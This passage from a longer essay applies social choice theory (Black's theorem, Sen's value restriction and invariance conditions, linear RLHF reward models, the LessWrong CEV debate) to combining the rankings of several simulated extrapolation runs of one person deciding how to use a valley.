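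A ranking is *single-peaked* on a line if it never puts an option below both an option to its left and an option to its right. A profile is single-peaked if every run's ranking is single-peaked on the same line. The line has to be shared because any ranking without ties is single-peaked on the line that lists the options in its own order.

Suppose that three runs end as follows.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
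|---|---|---|---|
| Top | x | y | z |
| Middle | y | z | y |
| Bottom | z | x | x |

All three rankings are single-peaked on the line x, y, z. Runs 2 and 3 rank y above x, Runs 1 and 2 rank y above z, and Runs 2 and 3 rank z above x. The majority ranking is therefore y, z, x, which puts the farm (y) at the top even though only Run 2 ranks it first.

### Black's theorem

The median run is the middle one when the runs are ordered by where their favorites fall on the shared dimension. By Black's theorem, if the number of runs is odd, no run has ties, and the profile is single-peaked, then majority voting on each pair gives a transitive ranking with the median run's favorite at the top.

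The median run's favorite, m, beats any option a to its left because more than half of the runs have their favorite at m or further right. For each of these runs, m is either the favorite or lies between the favorite and a, so the run ranks m above a. The same argument with left and right exchanged shows that m beats any option to its right.

The majority ranking also has no cycles. Suppose majorities rank a above b, b above c, and c above a. Any two majorities share a run, so some run ranks a above b and b above c, which puts c last of the three. By the same reasoning, some run puts a last and some run puts b last. But one of the three options lies between the other two on the line, and no single-peaked ranking puts that option last, so the cycle is impossible.

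For the same reason, no line fits the rankings in the base example. Run 1 puts the town last, Run 2 puts the wild valley last, and Run 3 puts the farm last. Whichever option the designer placed in the middle, some run would rank it below both its neighbors.

Majority voting satisfies weak Pareto and IIA on any domain, and under the conditions of Black's theorem its output is also transitive. No run is a dictator if, for each run, the domain includes a profile in which the others outvote it. The designer therefore gives up only unrestricted domain. The proof of Arrow's theorem fails at the group contraction step, which needs the base example, because the restricted domain excludes that example.

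With single-peaked rankings, majority voting is guaranteed to give a transitive result only if the number of runs is odd, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Suppose Run 1 ranks the farm first, the town second and the wild valley third, while Run 2 ranks the valley first, the farm second and the town third. Both rankings are single-peaked on the line valley, farm, town. The valley ties with both the farm and the town, but both runs rank the farm above the town, so the result is not transitive.

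A designer can avoid this by making one more run. If the rankings belong to a fixed, even number of people, the designer can instead add a *phantom voter*, an idea Hervé Moulin introduced in 1980. A phantom voter is a ranking that the designer fixes in advance and that is single-peaked on the same line. For example, the phantom might rank the options by how easily people could later undo them, which gives x, y, z. In the two-run case, the combined ranking would then be x, y, z. The phantom can't overturn a unanimous preference, because the real voters outnumber it.

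### Sen's value restriction

A weaker condition than single-peakedness is enough to rule out cycles. A cycle among a, b and c requires at least one run with each of the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Together, these rankings put every option in every position, so the cycle is impossible if one of the options never takes one of the positions in any run.

Amartya Sen generalized this in 1966. His condition, *value restriction*, requires every set of three options to include one that no run ranks first among the three, one that no run ranks second, or one that no run ranks last. If the number of runs is odd and there are no ties, majority voting is then transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several narrower conditions that imply value restriction.

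| Condition | What it excludes for three options | When it might hold in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | One option is never last | Every run finds the farm a tolerable compromise |
| Single-caved | One option is never first | Every run sees the farm as a half-measure |
| Separable into two groups | One option is never in the middle | Each run wants the town above all else or rejects it outright |

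Like Black's condition, value restriction gives up only unrestricted domain, and the excluded position can differ from one set of three options to another. But a list of 20 options has 1,140 sets of three. A designer who expects all the runs to share one line can justify Black's condition for every set at once, while value restriction might need a separate reason for each.

### When runs would share a dimension

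One reason to expect a shared line is that the runs differ only in how far they extend a single trait. Suppose they agree on the facts and on everything else Fred values, but end with different degrees of impartiality. Let t, from 0 to 1, be the weight a run gives to strangers, and 1 − t the weight it gives to Fred.

| | Value to Fred | Value to strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Wild valley (x) | 10 | 0 |
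| Farm (y) | 7 | 6 |
| Town (z) | 0 | 10 |

The wild valley is then worth 10 − 10t, the farm 7 − t and the town 10t. A run ranks the options x, y, z if t is below 1/3; y, x, z if t is between 1/3 and 1/2; y, z, x if t is between 1/2 and 7/11; and z, y, x if t is above 7/11. These are the four single-peaked rankings.

The farm is a good compromise in this example. If it were worth only 4 to Fred and 4 to strangers, runs with t near 1/2 would rank it last, and the profile might no longer be single-peaked. Majority voting would still not cycle, because each pair of options changes order at most once as t rises. So if the run with the median t ranks one option above another, all the runs on at least one side of it do the same, and together with the median run they form a majority. The majority ranking is therefore always the median run's ranking.

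This argument fails if the runs also differ in a second trait, such as how much they care about wild animals. It also fails if the order in which Fred hears the arguments shapes his ranking, as in the base example, which came from rotating that order.

As with any restricted domain, before choosing the rule for combining the rankings, the designer needs a reason to expect that they will share a single dimension. Finding a dimension that fits the rankings after the extrapolations have run is not enough.

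### Evidence from deliberation

The philosopher Christian List points out that differing rankings can be combined without cycles if they have enough structure. He uses the term *meta-agreement* for agreement about the dimension on which the options lie, rather than about which option is best.

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues tested whether discussion moves people toward single-peaked rankings. They use energy policy to illustrate how it might. People learn that coal is cheap but dirty, that gas is cleaner but costs more, and that wind is cleaner still and costs even more. They come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, order the three sources along it, and rank them by distance from their favorite.

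The data came from nine Deliberative Polls. Organizers of these polls interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials, bring them together for a weekend of moderated small-group discussions and questions to experts, and then interview them again. Between 132 and 343 people took part in each poll. Across the polls, participants ranked three to five options on each of thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas, an Australian republic and tax sharing among towns around New Haven.

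For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the most participants and recorded the share whose rankings were single-peaked on it. If no one ranks options as tied, this share is at least two-thirds with three options and at least a third with four.

The share rose from 51% to 61% on average across the thirteen issues. The largest rise was on tax sharing, from 52% to 80%. The table groups the issues by how much public attention they had received before the poll and gives changes in percentage points. The last two columns cover only ten issues because three polls included too few factual questions to measure knowledge.

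| Earlier attention | Issues | Share before | Change | Change among the better informed | Change among the less informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 49% | +14 | +21 | +13 |
| Moderate | 3 | 31% | +12 | +13 | +10 |
| High | 3 | 75% | −1 | +8 | −11 |

Agreement about the best option fell on average and rose on only four issues. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, analyzed a randomized experiment within the New Haven poll, in which half the participants discussed the airport before tax sharing and half discussed them in the opposite order. List and colleagues report that in each group, most or all of the rise in single-peakedness on tax sharing came around the time that group discussed the issue. This makes it less likely that the briefing materials or the repeated interviews caused the rise.

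Even after the discussions, the best line never fitted more than 81% of participants, so a designer could not rely on rankings being single-peaked. A partial fit makes cycles rarer but does not rule them out. *Partial Single-Peakedness* describes 1969 simulations by R. G. Niemi in which majority rankings were more often transitive when a larger proportion of voters had single-peaked rankings.

The evidence about runs is also indirect. Poll participants hear one another's reasons, while Fred's runs may proceed separately, although List and colleagues think people could reach a shared dimension by thinking alone. The polls lasted a weekend, while a run might simulate fifty years. The share of single-peaked rankings did not rise overall on the issues people had already thought about most, so more reflection might add little. The best-fitting line also changed on eight of the thirteen issues,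 which suggests that runs that stop at different times might fit different lines.

A designer could try to create a shared dimension by giving every run the same briefing, with the options already arranged on a line, but the arrangement would favor some options. With three options on a line and an odd number of runs, the middle option wins unless more than half of the runs rank the same end first.

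### Two or more dimensions

Black's theorem does not extend to options that differ in more than one respect. Suppose the AI must decide how many hectares of the valley to farm and how many houses to build. Each run prefers plans closer to its ideal, treating a difference of one hectare like a difference of one house. Run 1's ideal is 20 hectares and 20 houses, Run 2's is 30 hectares and 20 houses, and Run 3's is 20 hectares and 30 houses.

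The table shows a series of majority votes, each between the current plan and a new one. The middle columns give each run's distance from the plan.

| Hectares, houses | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Runs that prefer it to the plan above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23, 23 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | |
| 25, 25 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 2 and 3 |
| 16, 25 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 6.4 | 1 and 3 |
| 25, 33 | 13.9 | 13.9 | 5.8 | 2 and 3 |
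| 25, 8 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 22.6 | 1 and 2 |

Each new plan beats the one before it by two runs to one, but all three runs rank the first plan above the last.

Every plan in this example loses to some other plan. If a plan is not on the straight line through two runs' ideals, it loses to the nearest point on that line, because that point is closer to both ideals. An undefeated plan would therefore have to lie on all three such lines, and no point does.

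Charles Plott showed in 1967 that undefeated plans are rare when there are two or more dimensions. A plan is typically undefeated only if one voter's ideal is exactly at the plan and the other voters pair off so that the members of each pair want to move in opposite directions. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that if voters rank plans by distance from their ideals and no plan is undefeated, a series of majority votes can lead from any plan to any other, so whoever chooses the order of the votes can choose the outcome.

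Requiring a larger majority can restore some stability. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) gives conditions on the spread of voters' preferences under which no option can defeat the mean voter's favorite if a challenger needs 64% of the votes. Three isolated runs do not meet these conditions, since two of the three, or 67%, can overturn any plan. Many runs clustered around a center might meet them, but a 64% rule leaves many pairs of plans undecided.

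### Linear and distance-based preferences

Researchers have adopted related restrictions in work on training language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's responses, and developers fit a *reward model* that gives each response a score consistent with those comparisons. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. When people disagree, the reward model combines their preferences.

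In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study a version of this problem that they call *linear social choice*. Each response has a fixed list of numbers c₁, …, c_d, called its features. Each person has a weight for every feature, θ₁, …, θ_d, and ranks responses by the weighted sum θ₁c₁ + … + θ_d c_d. The combined ranking must also come from such a set of weights.

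How much this restricts the rankings depends on the number of features. If the only feature is how much people build in the valley, the only possible rankings are x, y, z and its reverse, and an odd number of runs cannot produce a cycle. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gives a similar example with three options, where only two of the six rankings are possible. But with two features, if the three options do not lie on a straight line in the space of features, suitable weights can produce all six rankings, including those of the base example, and Arrow's theorem applies in full.

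With 20 options and two features, at most 380 of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ strict rankings are possible. Even a restriction this severe does not necessarily prevent cycles.

The linear model's main benefit is that it needs less information, because someone's weights determine their ranking of responses they have never seen. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish a nearly indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. If preferences are linear and some mild conditions hold, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. Needing fewer comparisons matters less for runs, because a designer can ask a simulated Fred as many questions as needed. Predicting how a run would rank plans it never considered could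 be more useful if the AI has millions of plans to compare.

The linear model can also conflict with weak Pareto. Ge and colleagues proved that the usual methods of fitting a reward model can rank a response above one that everyone prefers to it. In their example, one group weights two features (1, 1) and another weights them (−1, 0). The groups rank three widely spaced responses in opposite orders, and with suitable group sizes the best compromise weights are close to (1, 0).

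If we add a near-copy of one response, with 0.01 less of the first feature and 0.02 more of the second, both groups score the copy 0.01 higher than the original, but it scores about 0.01 lower under the compromise weights. This happens because the large disagreements determine the fit, and the small difference on which both groups agree hardly affects it.

Ge and colleagues constructed a different rule that satisfies weak Pareto and returns the majority ranking whenever that ranking is transitive and linear. They proved that no linear rule can satisfy weak Pareto if it uses only which alternative the majority prefers in each pair.

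Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found the same failure in more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. For linear models, they recovered weak Pareto in an idealized setting where the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions and the differences are equally large. They treat written principles such as helpfulness as the voters, much as Okasha treated scientific criteria.

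All this research concerns human feedback on a chatbot's responses, not extrapolated values. To use the linear model for runs, a designer would need features that describe outcomes such as uses of the valley, and every run's ranking would have to depend on the same features. Extrapolation may undermine this assumption, because as Fred learns more, he may come to care about something that none of the features represents.

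Other models treat both voters and options as points and measure a voter's dissatisfaction with an option by the distance between them. These models can still produce cycles, as in the example of hectares and houses, but they limit how bad a majority's choice can be. If at least half of the runs rank a above b, the total distance from all the runs to a is at most three times the total distance to b.

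The proof uses the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. A run that prefers a is no further from a than from b, so the distance between a and b is at most twice that run's distance to b. A run that prefers b is further from a than from b by at most the distance between a and b. If each run that prefers b is paired with a different run that prefers a, these extra distances add up to at most twice the total distance to b. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) derives bounds of this kind from the same inequality.

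The bound applies to a single vote. Losses can accumulate over a series of votes, as in the table of plans, where the total distance rises from 19.5 to 48.6. Adding distances also assumes that a unit of distance means the same in every run, which the rankings alone cannot establish.

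## Strength of preference and comparison between runs in Sen's framework

A ranking shows that Run 1 prefers the wild valley (x) to the farm (y), but not how strongly. Arrow's rules take only rankings as input, so they must treat strong and slight preferences alike. In 1970 Amartya Sen generalized Arrow's framework so that a rule could also use strength of preference, which makes it possible to ask what kinds of extra information remove the impossibility.

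### From rankings to scores

In Sen's framework, each run i supplies a *utility function* uᵢ, which gives every alternative a numerical score, with higher scores for alternatives that the run ranks higher. A profile is now a list of utility functions, ⟨u₁, …, uₙ⟩, and a *social welfare functional* is a rule that turns each such profile into one combined ranking.

A designer could obtain scores by offering lotteries to the simulated Fred. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if someone's preferences among lotteries meet certain axioms, we can score the outcomes so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average score. Suppose that at the end of Run 1 Fred ranks the wild valley first and the town (z) last, and is indifferent between a farm and a lottery with a 60% chance of the valley and a 40% chance of the town. If we score the valley 10 and the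 town 0, the farm must score 6.

Here is the base example with scores for all three runs.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Total | Total with Run 1 tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild valley (x) | 10 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 33 |
| Farm (y) | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 28 |
| Town (z) | 0 | 8 | 10 | 18 | 18 |

Majority voting still cycles, but the totals rank the options z, y, x. However, the designer chose the number 10 for Run 1's favorite. Run 1 scores of 30, 18 and 0 would describe the same choices among lotteries, because the farm would still lie 60% of the way from the town to the valley. With those scores the totals rank the options x, y, z, reversing the earlier order, although Fred's preferences in each run have not changed. Adding the scores is meaningful only if ten points in Run 1 represent as strong a preference as ten points in Run 2.

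### Which differences between scores count

Sen specified which profiles contain the same information and required the rule to return the same ranking for all of them. This requirement is called an *invariance condition*. It has two parts, the type of scale and the comparisons between runs.

On an ordinal scale only the order of the scores matters, so we can apply any increasing function to them without losing information. On a cardinal scale we can change only the unit and the zero point, replacing u with au + b, where a is positive, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. On a ratio scale the zero point is fixed and we can change only the unit, as when we convert centimeters to inches.

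Comparability concerns whether we may rescale each run's scores separately. If scores are not comparable between runs, tripling only Run 1's scores changes nothing that the rule may use. If they are fully comparable, it means that Run 1's preferences are stronger, and the rule may respond. Stegenga had described comparability as a "needless constraint" on two travelers choosing a holiday, who would have to rescale their utilities together. In his 2015 reply, Okasha stressed that comparability restricts the rule, not the individuals.

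Arrow's conditions carry over to Sen's framework with small changes. Unrestricted domain now covers every profile of scores. IIA becomes *independence of irrelevant utilities*, which requires the combined order of x and y to depend only on the scores the runs give to x and y. Unlike Arrow's IIA, this condition allows the rule to use the size of those scores.

To recover Arrow's theorem we must add *ordinal non-comparability*, the condition that the combined ranking stays the same when we apply any increasing function to each run's scores, possibly a different function for each run. As Okasha notes, Arrow's IIA is equivalent to independence of irrelevant utilities and ordinal non-comparability together.

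- Suppose the combined order of x and y depends only on how each run orders them. Then the scores of other alternatives cannot affect it, and neither can an increasing function, which leaves every run's order unchanged. Both conditions therefore hold.
- Suppose instead that both conditions hold, and take two profiles in which each run orders x and y in the same way. For each run, some increasing function turns its scores for x and y in the first profile into its scores for them in the second. Apply these functions to the whole first profile. By ordinal non-comparability, the combined ranking does not change. The altered profile now matches the second one on x and y, so by independence of irrelevant utilities the two have the same combined order of x and y. That order therefore depends only on how the runs order the pair.

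Separating the two conditions matters because the reasons for one may not support the other. Stegenga thinks that only independence of irrelevant utilities is a principled requirement on theory choice, and that scientists would be irrational to ignore information about strength when they have it. Similarly, the practical case for IIA is a reason to ignore the runs' scores for other uses of the land, but not to ignore how strongly each run prefers the valley to the farm.

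### Why strength within each run is not enough

A cardinal scale records how strong each of a run's preferences is compared with its others. Sen proved that the impossibility remains even with this information if we can still rescale each run separately.

The proof uses the same argument as before, because a change of unit and zero point can turn any two scores into any other two in the same order. Suppose Run 1 scores the valley 10 and the farm 6 in one profile, and 10 and 9 in another. The formula 0.25u + 7.5 turns 10 into 10 and 6 into 9. A rule that must ignore such changes therefore cannot distinguish a large preference for the valley from a small one. In general, the formula needs

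a = (v(x) − v(y)) / (u(x) − u(y)),

where u is the run's scores in the first profile and v its scores in the second. This number is positive whenever the run orders x and y in the same way in both. If the run ties them in both, a shift of the zero point is enough. Arrow's IIA therefore follows again, and his theorem with it.

A cardinal scale contains more information than a ranking only when there are at least three alternatives. For example, the scale might place the farm 60% of the way from the town to the valley, which is a fact about all three scores. Independence of irrelevant utilities prevents the rule from using the town's score when it orders the valley and the farm, so the rule cannot use this fact.

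*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) cites five works, published between 1970 and 1997, which show that the impossibility remains when individuals are limited to von Neumann and Morgenstern's kind of preferences. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) identifies an exception. If each individual only divides the options into two groups, such as acceptable and unacceptable, approval voting is the only rule that meets Arrow's conditions and treats everyone alike. It ranks options by how many individuals accept them. A designer could ask each run only which uses of the valley it finds acceptable, but would lose the distinction between a run's favorite and an option it only tolerates.

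### What comparison between runs permits

The table lists the main combinations of scale and comparability, with examples of rules that satisfy the remaining conditions. It follows the classification in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and adds the case of separate ratio scales. Every a and aᵢ is positive.

| Scale | Comparison between runs | Changes that the rule must ignore | What it permits |
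|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | None | A different increasing function for each run | Only dictatorships |
| Cardinal | None | aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | Only dictatorships |
| Ordinal | Levels | The same increasing function for every run | Leximin |
| Cardinal | Units | auᵢ + bᵢ | Utilitarian sums |
| Cardinal | Full: levels and units | auᵢ + b | Sums and leximin |
| Ratio, with no negative scores | Percentage changes only | aᵢuᵢ | Products |
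| Ratio | Full | auᵢ | Sums, leximin, and products if no score is negative |

The *utilitarian sum* ranks options by their total scores. It needs only comparable units, because adding a different constant to each run's scores changes every option's total by the same amount. If we add 50 to all of Run 2's scores, the totals in the base example become 63, 66 and 68, and the order does not change.

*Leximin* compares the options by their lowest scores, breaks ties by the second-lowest, and so on. It extends John Rawls's principle that a society should give priority to its worst-off members. In the base example every option has a lowest score of 0, and the second-lowest scores are 3 for the valley, 6 for the farm and 8 for the town, so leximin ranks them z, y, x. If Run 1's scores triple, the second-lowest scores become 3, 10 and 8, and the order becomes y, z, x.

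The fairness argument for leximin does not apply to runs. A designer might still use leximin out of caution, to avoid any option that scores very badly in even one run, but one faulty run could then decide the result. Ranking options by their median score would limit this risk and, like leximin, would only require levels to be comparable across runs.

The product rule multiplies each option's scores across the runs. It doesn't need a common unit, since tripling Run 1's scores triples every product and leaves the order unchanged. To avoid multiplying by zero, suppose that every score in the base example is one point higher. The products for x, y and z are then 44, 77 and 99, so the order is z, y, x.

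The product rule depends instead on where each run's zero point lies. If we add another 20 points to all the scores of Runs 2 and 3, the products become 5,544, 4,557 and 899, and the order is reversed. A zero point might have a natural meaning if 0 stood for an outcome that Fred regards as worth nothing. But some runs might then score the town below 0, and the rule can fail when scores are negative. If two runs both score the valley 1 and the town −2, the town's product is 4 and the valley's is 1, so the rule puts the town first even though both runs score the valley higher.

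Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark showed in 1997 that separate ratio scales avoid the impossibility if no score can be negative. Okasha reports this result and adds that they do not avoid it otherwise. But the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a *head-count rule* that meets all of Arrow's conditions even with negative scores. It ranks an option higher the fewer individuals score it below zero, and one fixed individual breaks ties. Multiplying a run's scores by a positive number never changes their signs, so the rule works with separate ratio scales. Okasha must therefore be assuming some further condition that excludes such rules. The head-count rule would still be a poor choice for the valley, because the tie-breaking run could determine most of its decisions.

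In 1980, Kevin Roberts gave a more general description of the available rules. *Roberts' weak welfarism theorem* (Hammond, 2021) restates it with a minor correction. If a functional satisfies unrestricted domain, independence of irrelevant utilities, the Pareto condition and a weak form of continuity, then some continuous function turns each option's scores into a single number, and an option with a higher number ranks above one with a lower number. Options with equal numbers need not tie. For a designer who accepts these conditions, choosing a rule therefore mostly means choosing that function.

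### The dispute over coherent extrapolated volition

These results help to settle the argument about CEV on LessWrong. In 2011, lukeprog proposed a way around Arrow's theorem that relied on a cardinal scale in the brain whose natural unit is action potentials per second, the rate at which neurons fire. He concluded that an AI could build a utility function from these signals and meet all the criteria that the theorem seemed to rule out.

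The conclusion doesn't follow from the cardinal scale alone, because Sen's theorem shows that Arrow's impossibility still holds when each person has a separate cardinal scale. A unit that meant the same in every brain would help, since the AI could then add up people's firing rates. The argument therefore depends on comparing one person's brain signals with another's.

Wei Dai replied in a comment that modern economists mostly use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory already, and that the main difficulty is combining different people's utility functions. The theory represents each person's preferences by an infinite family of utility functions that differ only in their units and zero points, and there is no obvious "natural" way to combine two such families. A brain might use one particular function from its family, but he thought it "morally indefensible" to combine people's preferences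 on that basis. lukeprog answered that he did not know how to solve this problem and that it was outside the scope of his post on Arrow's theorem. But the problem is central to the post, because Arrow's theorem applies until someone solves it.

Other commenters doubted the neuroscience or its relevance. Kaj Sotala thought the claim about brain signals might be a dangerous oversimplification and wanted it peer reviewed. Scott Alexander worried that the signals might measure something closer to wanting, whereas CEV should use something closer to approving. The user roystgnr asked what would happen if he altered his own mind so that all his utilities were 100 times larger. He would make the same decisions but have far more influence on any collective choice.

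This last objection applies to runs even though the versions of Fred they produce have no reason to cheat. Suppose one run leaves Fred calm and another leaves him excitable, but both Freds would make the same choices. If the AI measured strength of preference by firing rates, it would give the excitable Fred more weight. A rough model of Fred's beliefs and desires also might not contain any neurons to measure.

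*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* replied to lukeprog in 2013 by citing a theorem about cardinal preferences. Paul Samuelson had conjectured that Arrow's result would still hold if individuals and society expressed their preferences as von Neumann and Morgenstern utilities. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved this with an added continuity axiom. The 2013 post inferred that CEV could avoid the result only by modeling human preferences without a continuity axiom, and that such a model might be impossible.

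The post was right that cardinal preferences alone do not avoid the impossibility, but it was wrong about the role of continuity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory has a continuity axiom about one person's preferences among lotteries. As the commenter Nisan explained, the continuity in Schmeidler and Kalai's theorem is a property of the rule that combines people's preferences. Changing the model of Fred's preferences would therefore not avoid that condition.

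Yudkowsky asked what would go wrong if everyone had a utility function and the AI simply added them, ignoring their scales. Nisan answered that the theorem assumes we know each person's utilities only up to a change of unit and zero point, so the AI would first have to choose a particular function for each person, for example by setting each person's least favorite outcome to 0. But that choice would change if the AI left some outcomes out, which violates Schmeidler and Kalai's independence condition.

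Another commenter, Qiaochu Yuan, pointed out that the theorem doesn't cover Yudkowsky's procedure, because Yudkowsky had assumed that people's actual utility functions were meaningful and the theorem assumes they are not. The post's author accepted the correction. Yuan is right, and Sen's invariance conditions express the same distinction. Adding people's actual utilities meets Arrow's conditions, provided that a point of utility means the same for everyone.

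Even if utilities had a meaningful common unit, one person's could be so large that they outweighed everyone else's. Commenters called such a person a *utility monster*. gwern compared the incentive to become one to the incentive to stuff ballot boxes. Yuan suggested that someone could choose a set of values, brainwash a group of people into holding them, and then turn those people into utility monsters. hairyfigment thought a measurement trick might be enough, if whoever set up the measurement chose the person whose desires were easiest to satisfy.

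Yudkowsky agreed that the scale was the main issue. He described theorems by Stuart Armstrong suggesting that it is very hard to avoid outcomes everyone would want to change without adding utilities in some sense, though the theorems leave the scaling factors open. He doubted that they captured what he wanted. When sharing the gains from a trade with an AI that wanted only paperclips, he would refuse a split that gave it a whole star's worth of paperclips for every small happy being he gained, even if the trade left him better off. Another commenter, AlexMennen, asked why a sum that gave the paperclip maker a tiny weight would not express this. It seems that it would, but the question of who sets the weights remains.

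Yudkowsky also suggested imagining an auction in which every participant has the same amount of money, which would prevent utility monsters. Participants could pay to prevent an outcome as well as to bring one about. Removing an outcome that nobody was going to choose could then change how much others had to pay, and he thought this was morally right, which gives a reason to reject menu independence.

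The choice of scales for different people determines how much each person counts, so it is partly a question of fairness. Fairness does not require any particular scale for different runs of Fred, but the designer still needs a reason to choose one.

### Whether continuity offers a way out

Schmeidler and Kalai also concluded that their result does not hold without continuity. But Brandl and Brandt report that Hylland (1980), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, a comment on the earlier article, pointed out that the continuity assumption is not required. If so, a designer could not escape the result by using a discontinuous rule, under which a tiny change in one run's scores could cause a large change in the outcome.

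Both claims can be true only if they concern different versions of the theorem. Brandl and Brandt note that several versions exist, differing in their modeling assumptions and in whether the rule combines utilities or the preferences they represent. Hylland's comment therefore removes the continuity assumption from some version, but it does not show that Schmeidler and Kalai were wrong about theirs.

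Making the rule discontinuous will not help the designer if independence applies to every pair of options and each run can be rescaled separately. Arrow's IIA then follows, and some run is a dictator. The earlier argument from two scores establishes this without using continuity, so Schmeidler and Kalai's theorem must differ from Sen's either in its independence condition or in its definition of a dictator.

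Continuity also matters in practice because a run's scores are estimates, and a small error in one of them should not change what happens to the valley. However, *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences* proves that, with a finite number of options, no continuous rule for combining cardinal preferences both treats individuals alike and respects unanimity.

The difficulty can arise when a run is completely indifferent. Suppose a rule rescales each run's scores so that the run's best option gets 1 and its worst gets 0. A run that scores the valley 0.001 and everything else 0 then gives the valley a full point, while a run that scores everything 0 gives it none. Whether this counts as a jump depends on the definition of a small change. Yuan objected that Schmeidler and Kalai's definition separates complete indifference from every other preference, however slight, and Nisan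 agreed that the definition was wrong.

### Two scientific rules that use more than rankings

Okasha illustrates Sen's approach with two methods that scientists already use to compare theories. The first, Bayesian inference, multiplies a theory's *prior probability* (how likely it was before the evidence) by its *likelihood* (how probable the evidence would be if the theory were true). Okasha treats the prior and the likelihood as two voters and their product as the combined score.

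Suppose a scientist compares three theories, A, B and C, in two situations that differ only in the prior probabilities.

| | Likelihood | Prior in case 1 | Product in case 1 | Prior in case 2 | Product in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

In both cases the priors rank the theories A, B, C and the likelihoods rank them C, B, A. The Bayesian rule ranks them C, B, A in the first case and A, B, C in the second. A rule that used only these rankings would have to give the same result in both cases. The Bayesian rule satisfies weak Pareto, independence of irrelevant utilities and non-dictatorship because it uses the actual probabilities.

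The Bayesian rule does not satisfy unrestricted domain, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and the priors of competing theories cannot add up to more than 1. Okasha proves that this restriction is not why the rule escapes Arrow's impossibility. We can map any scores into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order, then divide one criterion's scores by their total so that they add up to 1. The restricted domain therefore still allows the rankings that Arrow's theorem requires. If the rule could use only the order of the probabilities, the impossibility would apply.

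Okasha's other example is the *Akaike criterion*, which statisticians use to decide how complicated a curve to fit to noisy data. It takes the logarithm of a hypothesis's likelihood and subtracts the number of adjustable coefficients in its family of curves, which is two for straight lines and three for parabolas. If the best line has a log-likelihood of −12 and the best parabola −11.5, their scores are −14 and −14.5, so the line scores higher. If the parabola's log-likelihood is −10 instead, its score is −13 and it beats the line. In both cases the parabola fits better and the line is simpler, so the rankings by fit and by simplicity are the same. The rule can avoid over-fitting because its scores depend on how much better the parabola fits.

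Stegenga objects that these examples cover little of science. Counting coefficients can't show whether it was simpler to think that genes were made of protein or of DNA, which biologists debated in the 1940s. Someone might say that the oxygen theory was more fruitful than the phlogiston theory, but it would be meaningless to say that the difference was greater than that between two theories of motion. He also asks where Kuhn's criteria, such as scope and fruitfulness, fit in. If scientists use them to set the prior probabilities, they need a rule for turning several criteria into one number, and Arrow's problem would arise for that rule.

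In his reply, Okasha agrees that richer information is only sometimes available and says he never claimed otherwise. He also says he did not mean to defend Kuhn's particular list, since he was interested in the general idea that theory choice depends on several criteria. This answers the complaint about Kuhn's list but does not explain where the prior probabilities come from. Stegenga's objection is strongest on that question, because a rule that starts with comparable numbers avoids the problem only if scientists obtained those numbers without first combining bare rankings.

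Scores from different runs may not be comparable. Lotteries can measure how strong Fred's preference is within each run, but there is no common measure for comparing its strength in Run 1 with its strength in Run 2. The prior and the likelihood, by contrast, are both probabilities, which have a fixed meaning.

Some runs may not yield strengths of preference at all. A detailed model of Fred might give consistent answers about lotteries, while a rough one could only rank the options. Stegenga raised the corresponding problem for theories and knew of no work on it. Okasha pointed him to two papers on combining ordinal and cardinal scales, one by Anna Khmelnitskaya and one by Khmelnitskaya and Weymark. Stegenga suggested converting all the information to rankings, which would make it comparable but would restore Arrow's impossibility.

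### Many acceptable rules

If a designer can make the runs' scores fully comparable, several rules become available, as Okasha pointed out for theories, and these rules can disagree. Suppose three runs score the options as follows, with a common unit and a common zero.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Sum | Lowest score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild valley (x) | 12 | 12 | 1 | 25 | 1 | 144 |
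| Farm (y) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 125 |
| Town (z) | 9 | 9 | 3 | 21 | 3 | 243 |

The sum ranks the wild valley first, leximin ranks the farm first, and the product ranks the town first. All three rules satisfy Arrow's conditions in Sen's framework, so the designer cannot use those conditions to choose among them.

Choosing between these rules for people involves a moral disagreement about how to weigh large gains for some against losses for others, but choosing between them for runs is closer to a question of estimation. If each run's score for the valley is Fred's true score plus a random error, the average is a natural estimate of the true score, and ranking options by average gives the same order as ranking them by sum. If a few runs go badly wrong, the median may be a better estimate.

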